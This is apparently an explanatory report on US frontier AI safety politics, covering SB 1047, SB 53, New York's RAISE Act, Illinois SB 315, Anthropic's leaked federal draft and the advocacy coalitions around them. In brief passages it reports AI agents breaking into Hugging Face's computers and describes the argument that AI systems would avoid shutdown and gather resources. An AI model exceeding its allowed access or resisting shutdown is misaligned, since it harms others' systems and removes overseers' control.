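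Some executives seem to have had direct access to the president's staff. TensorFeed, a little-known AI news site, reported that the White House withdrew an order on federal AI reviews hours before its planned signing on May 28, 2026, after calls from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. If the report is right, it would be rare evidence of Meta and xAI privately opposing federal oversight, though it wouldn't prove that the calls changed the decision. Trump had issued an order on AI by June 10.

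Employees often disagree with their employers. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve SB 1047, but their employers still opposed it. Staff opinion probably matters more at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which many people join because they worry about AI.

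The remaining explanation is sincere belief, which is hard to measure, but the companies' positions are hard to explain without it. Lawfare quotes Anthropic describing its existence as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it's better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. A company that believes this has a reason to seek rules for the whole industry, because it can't make its rivals careful on its own. Business interests alone would have put Anthropic close to OpenAI's position in 2024, since the two sold much the same product to much the same customers. On SB 53, though, both belief and business interests gave Anthropic reason to endorse the bill, so its endorsement is little evidence of which mattered more.

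### Do safety rules help large companies shut out rivals?

Critics of safety bills have a simpler explanation: regulatory capture, the steering of regulation toward the interests of the companies it is meant to control. Andreessen argued this in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, borrowing an old analogy to Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol on principle and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from startups and open-source competitors. In October 2025 Sacks, still at the White House, applied the argument to Anthropic, accusing it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

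Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If lawyers, tests and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 20 percent.

If large companies were mainly trying to shut out rivals, they would support safety bills and resist exemptions for small firms. They would also prefer licenses, which keep newcomers out, to liability, which poses the greatest risk to companies with the most customers and money.

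SB 1047 is the best test of the argument so far, and it counts against it. The bill would have exempted nearly every startup, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought it. Amodei recalled in December 2026 that the big companies hated it far more than they hate legislation in general. The political alliances don't fit the argument either. On Andreessen's account, startup investors and the leaders of big AI companies should be opponents, but his firm and OpenAI's president both gave money to Leading the Future.

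The thresholds also count against the argument. Anthropic praised SB 53's exemptions, saying that startups and smaller companies "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". In 2025, Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that, under rules based on models, a threshold set today will catch smaller companies later. At the earlier speed and price for H100 chips, a training run at the usual threshold would cost about $139 million. If the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, the same run would cost about $23 million after five years, and many more companies could afford to exceed the threshold.

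But better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a company build an equally capable model with fewer operations and so stay below the threshold. Ball observes that the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their skill to later training, fell below thresholds designed before such models existed. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude suggests that this second problem is more pressing. Ball would rather regulate companies than individual models, and SB 53's revenue test is a step in that direction.

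Other cases fit the capture argument better. OpenAI was the market leader when Altman proposed licenses, and a licensing agency could have slowed its challengers even with an exemption for small projects. Limits on open weights would remove free competitors to the closed companies, and critics of Amodei's December post accused him of wanting that. The proposal to slow frontier development, if applied equally to everyone, would tend to preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. But it would also delay Anthropic's own products while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

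The claim that large companies use safety bills to keep out startups has little support. But companies can also capture regulation by making it too weak to burden them, and the best evidence for that comes from a bill that Anthropic wrote.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, an outside evaluator would have examined each developer's models and practices for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, took the same basic approach. But Anthropic's version would have let evaluators certify themselves, with no licenses or official standards (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The developer could have paid its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found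 an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

The department could not then have blocked the model itself. It would have had to ask a federal court, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out what it would have had to show:

- The danger was foreseeable and imminent.
- It threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
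- It came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The judge would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluators. According to Hashim, the judge would also have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

The draft would have preempted state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois, but not child-safety laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did much the same. Anthropic's text would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

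Many of the angriest critics had wanted Anthropic to succeed in Washington. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Supporters of private oversight had foreseen this serious flaw. Ball's own plan relies on competing private bodies, but the government would authorize and supervise them, partly to keep them from competing by lowering their standards.

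Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047 under its former name, Encode Justice, noticed that the draft bill did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. He thought the bill would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, objected that the draft would override state laws without creating a federal system able to adapt. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined a safe model, so tightening the rules would have required another act of Congress. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

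An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the text, saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A few days later Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, gave a longer reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's policy framework as a bill, and that the draft left out things the company wanted, including Amodei's new ideas about slowing down.

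Cimino's firmest promise was on preemption: Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also conceded that the damage thresholds might need another look, though he noted that they came from California law. But California uses those figures to define the risks a developer must plan for, while Anthropic's draft made them part of what the government had to prove before it could stop a model, a much harder test to meet in an emergency.

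He offered only to discuss the court procedure further. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, and that courts should guard against its abuse without setting the bar so high that nobody ever uses the power.

This argument deserves more sympathy than it received. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech by designating it a supply-chain risk. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). An administration that can block any model on its own authority could threaten to block one from a company it dislikes, regardless of how dangerous the model is. Bullock himself had written for LawAI in July that the government was using powers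 never designed for frontier AI, with "no due process for the affected company", and that Congress should fix this quickly.

The dispute is about whether a model should stay available while the court decides. Cimino compared the draft to emergency powers over workplace hazards. Mowshowitz answered that under workplace-safety law the government can get a temporary order, lasting at most five days, without notifying the employer first. He accepted that officials might abuse a power to block models and wanted companies to be able to challenge an order quickly, but only after the model was offline. A short emergency order followed by a prompt hearing would address most of Anthropic's concern about abuse. Holding the hearing first is riskier, especially for an open-weight model, which thousands of people could download before the judge ruled.

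Amodei was more apologetic than Cimino. In his December post, he accepted responsibility for two mistakes: presenting the text as if it were a complete bill, and making its preemption clause too broad. He also wrote that he had never read the draft, because it was not a major effort to pass a law. This makes it less likely that he deliberately planned to weaken federal regulation. The draft could still have done harm, because Anthropic gave it to lawmakers who had asked what the company wanted.

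Amodei wrote the post in response to Bullock, who had argued that people should now judge Anthropic by its actions. He said the company would support what it had said it would support, according to the translation in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He committed Anthropic to all of his November principles and to federal rules that mainly set a minimum for the states. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state frontier AI laws, but Trahan has since revised it. According to Hashim and colleagues' December comparison, the revised bill, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic will soon have to show whether it accepts those terms.

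## Who supports the bills, and what divides the supporters?

Anthropic's leaked draft angered a coalition that had been growing since the fight over SB 1047. That bill's backers included several unions besides SAG-AFTRA, such as the Iron Workers and the service employees' union SEIU, according to a sponsors' list reprinted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. By 2026, consumer groups, child-safety campaigners and social conservatives were signing letters alongside AI safety organizations.

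### The letter of September 16

In mid-September 2026, two senators, Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT), were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A day after that report, 20 organizations and five individuals told the Senate's leaders what they expected of any federal law. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and made three minimum demands:

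- The government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluators must examine advanced models, and companies must not be able to opt out.
- Federal law must set a floor and leave states free to add stricter rules.

| Kind of signatory | Names |
|---|---|
| AI safety and AI policy groups | Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
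| Consumer and child-safety groups | Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Design It For Us |
| Government and corporate watchdogs | Common Cause, Demand Progress Action, Issue One, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |
| Other groups | CommonDefense.us (veterans), Economic Security Project Action (economic policy), Institute for Family Studies (social conservatives) |
| Individuals | Alex Bores, Malo Bourgon, Daniel Kokotajlo, Girish Sastry, Alexander Turner |

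Twelve of the 20 organizations don't work mainly on AI, and many of those came to the subject through social media. In a civil-society letter in February, Americans for Responsible Innovation blamed harm to families on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and asked senators not to create "a new shield for Big Tech" by overriding state AI laws.

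Social conservatives have other reasons. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wants AI to serve families and American workers. In a release for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*, he accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

Unions and safety groups each have their own priorities, but they evidently still help each other. No union signed the September letter. However, the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, signed another letter to Congress, about workers and communities, along with Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute. The Economic Policy Institute published that letter.

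### Why do AI researchers disagree?

The Carnegie Endowment noted that SB 1047 also exposed rifts among AI researchers. Expertise alone doesn't explain these rifts. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagreed about the bill, though they had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks.

Hinton and Bengio fear that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably do what developers intend. A system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it succeed. They also want the law to require precautions of every company, because they think competition pushes companies to take risks that none would take otherwise.

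LeCun thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text, don't understand the physical world well, and can't plan. He argued in 2024 that nobody yet had a design for a machine smarter than a house cat, so rules for controlling superhuman machines were premature. He expects engineers to build safe goals into such machines when they come, and thinks that regulating research in the meantime would mostly hurt open science.

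Andrew Ng shares some of LeCun's skepticism. In 2015, he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But his main objection to SB 1047 is that laws should regulate applications rather than the technology, which doesn't depend on how soon powerful AI arrives.

The break-in at Hugging Face weakens LeCun's argument for waiting, because OpenAI's agents attacked the company's computers without a human understanding of the physical world. The episode shows that a loss of control can begin with the kind of model LeCun considers a dead end, though it doesn't prove Hinton and Bengio right about a catastrophe.

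Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a third position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organizations will change much more slowly than the models. For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. Two of the three had set out the basis for this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

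Kapoor and colleagues complain that some of the industry's fiercest critics share the worldview of AI executives. They argue that both groups treat the models' capabilities as nearly the only thing that matters, so the critics concentrate on slowing the development of those capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slower change can provide useful time. But because they expect powerful models to remain widely available, they give more priority to resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and failures. They are also less convinced that AI will soon automate AI research. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents.

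Slow adoption of AI by institutions offers less protection against deliberate attacks than against sudden economic upheaval. A criminal can immediately use AI against a hospital that may take years to adopt it. This is a good argument for resilience, but the hospital also needs time to prepare, and frontier AI bills could provide some.

### A narrow bill or a broad alliance?

After Newsom's veto, some of SB 1047's supporters wondered whether its narrow focus had been a mistake. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good. He asked on X whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" to campaign for one large bill that also covered disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors.

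Dean Ball argued against this the day after the veto, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* He thought SB 1047 had already tried to do too much. Liability had dominated the public debate, while major provisions such as identity checks on data-center customers had received little attention. He suggested separate bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and expected that a serious effort on any of them would produce something sensible.

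Ball saw most AI safety advocates as optimists about technology who feared one branch of it. He also worried that an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against disinformation would lead them to support rules for every use of AI. As an example, he cited a California requirement that would-be state contractors document how they use generative AI. He admitted that a broad alliance might well succeed politically, which was partly why it worried him.

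Scott Alexander, whose blog post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* gave the supporters' version of events, answered with a socialist slogan: "That already was the compromise." Wiener had weakened the bill repeatedly, and most of the big companies had fought it anyway. Alexander thought Ball should have to show that some opponents would accept a slightly weaker version. He had also noticed sympathetic articles in the socialist magazines Jacobin and Current Affairs, and concluded that fighting the technology companies had earned safety advocates some respect on the left. He proposed that the advocates compare the deals offered by Ball's side and by the socialists, and take the better one.

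Ball turned out to be right about part of this argument, since SB 53, a narrower bill, won the support of both Anthropic and Newsom within a year. But SB 53 requires much less of developers, so Alexander could reply that winning their support meant giving up a lot.

Ball's *Biography* describes him as later being the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In June 2026 he announced that he would lead a new OpenAI team on the company's AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). That job is not evidence that he was speaking for OpenAI in 2024. A month after the announcement, Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that a senior Trump administration official was attacking his views on regulation.

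*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published by the writer Anton Leicht in September 2025, makes a more detailed case against a mass movement. Leicht argued that movements need simple, stable demands, while good AI policy keeps changing. In his view, a movement built around a threshold of 10^25 operations would already be stuck with an unworkable demand. An AI safety movement would also lack a visible measure of success, such as the number of traffic deaths for road-safety campaigners, so more popular causes could easily take it over. He preferred small groups that speak for a particular constituency, as Encode does for young people.

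Leicht's forecasts have a mixed record. In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, he predicted that later bills would face a harder fight and that Newsom's criticism had damaged compute thresholds politically. Three states have since passed frontier AI laws, and all three use a compute threshold.

The argument for a broad alliance is mainly about political power. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, said that Congress will regulate AI one way or another and that organized groups will shape the result. Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so safety advocates would struggle to draw a large protest on their own. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed opposition to concentrated power as common ground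 with unions and churches.

### What the movement chose

So far the movement has mostly built a broad alliance to support narrow bills. In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In March, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon joined progressives, unions and faith groups in backing the Future of Life Institute's declaration, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The declaration contains more than 30 principles, on subjects ranging from human control to corporate accountability.

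The September letter is much narrower. Its signers mention rules for children's chatbots only as another issue that deserves attention, and they describe the risks of advanced AI as "catastrophic and plausibly existential". At least in this case, a broad coalition did not push extreme risks off the agenda, despite Leicht's fear that it would.

His warning about reputation has proved more accurate. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted on the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned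 the attack.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also found little cohesion in the alliance, which includes striking screenwriters, residents protesting against data centers and researchers writing about superintelligence. Kagan-Kans (2026) argued in *The left is missing out on AI* that much of the left still treats AI as something to hate, mock and ignore. People who think the technology barely works are unlikely to put much effort into a law about AI becoming too powerful.

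### Who pays for the advocacy?

Effective altruists and their donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety, and many leading figures in the field still share the same donors. One of the biggest is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2022 it gave more than $5 million to the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm later co-sponsored SB 1047.

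Critics infer much more from these connections. Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to publicize AI risks as "propaganda" backed by "unaccountable dark money". Dark money usually means political spending by groups that hide their donors, so the term doesn't fit a grant the donor has published. But US law doesn't generally require advocacy organizations to name their donors, so outsiders can trace only some of the money.

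David Sacks has also blamed effective altruists for the push to regulate AI. Leicht's explanation in *The Devil You Know* is that the Republican Party has no effective altruists for Sacks to offend. If he were as dismissive of people who worry about jobs or mental health, he would anger powerful Republican lawmakers.

Opponents of SB 1047 accused Dan Hendrycks of a conflict of interest over his stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company. He gave up the stake. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity. He then corrected this, saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million figure was for xAI shares that Hendrycks says he turned down.

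Supporters of regulation cite their poll results and the industry's own spending. Leading the Future, an industry-backed group, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026, although the safety side now has election money too, through Public First. The coalition's membership is better evidence of its independence, since Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen are all decades older than effective altruism. The safety groups also attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October, which suggests they don't exist to serve the company.

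Even so, the money hurts safety groups politically. Leicht reported that senior Trump officials watch where these groups get their funding and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the major donors. He fears they will come to dismiss genuine public support too. Some insiders understand the suspicion. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

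### How strict should the law be?

The coalition agrees that voluntary promises aren't enough, but its members disagree about what should replace them. Transparency rules have the widest support because companies would only have to disclose what they do. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft included safety frameworks and licensed auditors, but a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The signers of the September letter went further and asked for binding standards.

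By that measure, the revised FRONTIER Act still falls short because, as Hashim and colleagues report, it contains no binding federal safety standards. A supporter of AI safety legislation could reasonably accept it as a first step, or oppose it for fear that Congress wouldn't return to the subject for years.

Supporters also have to decide how much to trust the government. The MONITOR Act's licensing system would have independent organizations test models, while the SAFE AI Act would have government employees do it. The September letter doesn't call for licensing, which may have made it easier for such different groups to sign. Audits are becoming less controversial now that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

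Slowing AI development is the most divisive idea. On September 3, five sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the leading laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, with outsiders verifying that they kept to it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called such forms of coordination "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. They didn't address antitrust law, which often forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. On September 16, Bores also signed the letter to the Senate, which doesn't mention pacing.

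The SAFE AI Act would give that job to the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into developing models. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers go well beyond the September letter's minimum and are close to the approach Kapoor and colleagues criticize. Supporters of a slowdown complain instead about the bill's 18-month delay. The state lawmakers had appealed directly to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

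## Why did three states pass safety laws after SB 1047 failed?

The five state lawmakers who called for slower AI development in September 2026 had all sponsored laws that require much less. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and none of them includes SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

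| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended in 2026) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing; some large fine-tuners | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
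| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care, ability to shut a model down, no release at unreasonable risk | Follow its own published framework | Follow its own published framework | Follow its own published framework, from 2028 |
| Liability for harm | Attorney general could seek damages | None added | None added | None added |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
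| Maximum fine | 10 percent of a model's computing cost, 30 percent for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Two published comparisons of the state laws get details wrong. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for incidents, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that New York requires a single audit.

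The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the final text of SB 315, counts later training toward the compute threshold, as California's law does. In both states, the main fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that neglects its duties doesn't face them.

### The report Newsom asked for

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics how California should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. They circulated a draft report in March 2025 and published the final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill and offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify".

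They argued that because AI companies know far more about their models than the public or the state does, the law should make companies disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and give outsiders ways to check. They recommended protecting whistleblowers and setting up a system for reporting harm after a model's release, like those for drug side effects.

The report also addressed the demand for empirical evidence that Newsom and Lofgren had both made in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened. By that definition, a state doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe before acting. This position was closer to Wiener's than to that of SB 1047's opponents, though Li, one of the best-known opponents, had put her name to it.

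The recommendation on outside testing was less clear. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) described the report as recommending third-party audits. The report's summary calls outside evaluations a key tool, but it proposes a legal "safe harbor" that would protect researchers who test a model from being sued by its developer. This would not require the developer to hire an auditor.

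### California: much the same legislature, a different answer from Newsom

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the experts had published a draft. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). That vote is weak evidence of support for frontier AI rules, because Assembly amendments later added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) explains. Wiener's office and the bill's sponsors presented SB 53 as putting the experts' report into law.

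A July amendment added outside evaluation, but the final text only requires developers to disclose whether they used an evaluator. Supporters had praised a clause that let the attorney general redefine which developers counted as "large", but under the final bill the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definition. One change, however, broadened the bill by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

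Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored this bill, along with the Secure AI Project. The state's labor federation, the California Democratic Party and the University of California supported it. The opponents on the committee's list were business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association. No leading AI developer was on either side of the list as of September 9, though Anthropic endorsed the bill that month.

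The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 29–8. SB 1047 had passed by 48–16 and 30–9, so opposition had fallen by more than half in the Assembly but hardly changed in the Senate. Legislators had already passed the stronger bill, so Newsom was the one who had to change his position. He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

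### New York: the governor rewrites the bill

Gounardes and Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Their first version, published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required annual independent audits and protected whistleblowers. Fines could reach 5 percent of a developer's computing costs for its frontier models, or 15 percent for a repeat violation.

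The sponsors amended the bill twice in early June, and both houses passed it on June 12 despite what City & State (2025) called "intense, last-minute lobbying" by technology companies. By then the bill had lost its audit requirement, after complaints about the audits' cost and usefulness, and its whistleblower section, which Bores considered mostly redundant because state labor law already protected the same conduct.

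The remaining text was still much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The June version published by the New York State Senate banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. It also covered cheaper models trained to imitate a frontier model (a technique called distillation) if their computing cost more than $5 million.

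Hochul could negotiate changes to that text instead of signing or vetoing it as passed. By custom, New York's legislature doesn't send the governor a bill until she asks for it, which gives her time to work out these changes, called chapter amendments. MultiState estimates that Hochul has done this with about one bill in seven. The RAISE Act reached her on December 9, six months after it passed.

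City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Hochul opened with a proposal that was nearly word for word SB 53 and at first treated it as her best offer. The sponsors lost the ban on unsafe releases and the test based on computing costs, which would have covered some Chinese laboratories with little revenue. The maximum fines also fell to a tenth of what the legislature had passed.

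The sponsors did win some provisions that California's law lacks. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts when a developer has good reason to believe one has happened. Frameworks must describe in detail how a company *handles* its risks, while Hochul's draft would have required them to describe only how it "approaches" them.

The most important gain may be a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department can write rules to carry out the law "as needed", a power that California's law does not give its agency. New York could therefore tighten some of the duties without new legislation. The department also has experience regulating cybersecurity.

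Hochul signed the bill on December 19 and the amendments the following March. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the cuts to the conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. A press release from Gounardes, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), claims that large technology companies spent millions on lobbying. Hochul explained the cuts by saying that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Bores, who soon became a target of the industry's election spending, said the result proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". He was right, although the law is only slightly stronger than SB 53 and much weaker than the version he had passed in June.

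New York's procedure probably saved the bill, because it let a governor who disliked the June text get a law she was happy to sign. California has no equally established custom, so Newsom had to either sign SB 1047 more or less as it was or veto it.

### Illinois: how the audits survived

Illinois kept its audRequirement, although California and New York had both dropped theirs. Its law went further than either of theirs and passed with less opposition than California's SB 53.

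The debate in Illinois began with liability. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was too weak to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

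Neither bill became Illinois's frontier AI law. On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a new text as an amendment to SB 315, a bill from the previous year with the placeholder title "BUSINESS-TECH". The Senate passed it 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27, 16 days after the text appeared (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). SB 3444 went back to committee the day after the Senate vote. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6.

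Illinois took its audit clause almost directly from New York's abandoned first draft. Both texts require a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", starting no sooner than 90 days after it first qualifies as large. To prevent conflicts of interest, Illinois added that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other and that the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

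Some of those details addressed Republican objections. At the first committee hearing, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from becoming an auditor. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that later amendments specified who could conduct audits and what an audit should include, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The amendments reflected requests from the state's emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. Curran became a co-sponsor a week after the second hearing.

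The trade associations stayed opposed. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. That misdescribed the bill, which requires only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor. Kudon's better point was that many more companies will pass that threshold as the market grows.

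NetChoice raised the more serious problem that the bill relies on "generally accepted auditing standards" when none have been agreed on for frontier AI safety, and no organization licenses the auditors (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that a "developing robust ecosystem" of auditors already existed, according to Rewind 93.5. The delay until 2028 gives that ecosystem some time to develop, but the law doesn't create a standard for auditors to meet. Critics of Anthropic's draft federal bill made a similar complaint a few months after NetChoice, from the opposite political direction.

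Other parts of the same testimony described either a different bill or a different version of SB 315. Bos told a House committee on May 26 that SB 315 would ban the release of models posing an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and would cover emotional distress in children. The text the Senate had passed five days earlier did neither, and the House did not amend it.

Illinois kept the audits that New York had given up, partly because they are less demanding than they seem. An auditor checks whether a company obeys the law's disclosure rules and follows its own framework, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) also describes. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its plan, pass the audit and still release something risky.

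The companies' position had also changed. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. Anthropic says it was the first AI laboratory to support the bill, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The remaining opposition came from trade groups such as Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz. Two large states had already enacted the rest of the template, so the audits were the only major new demand left to debate.

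Illinois also risked less by regulating. Newsom had worried about driving away frontier AI developers, but none of the leading ones is headquartered in Illinois.

### Which explanations hold up?

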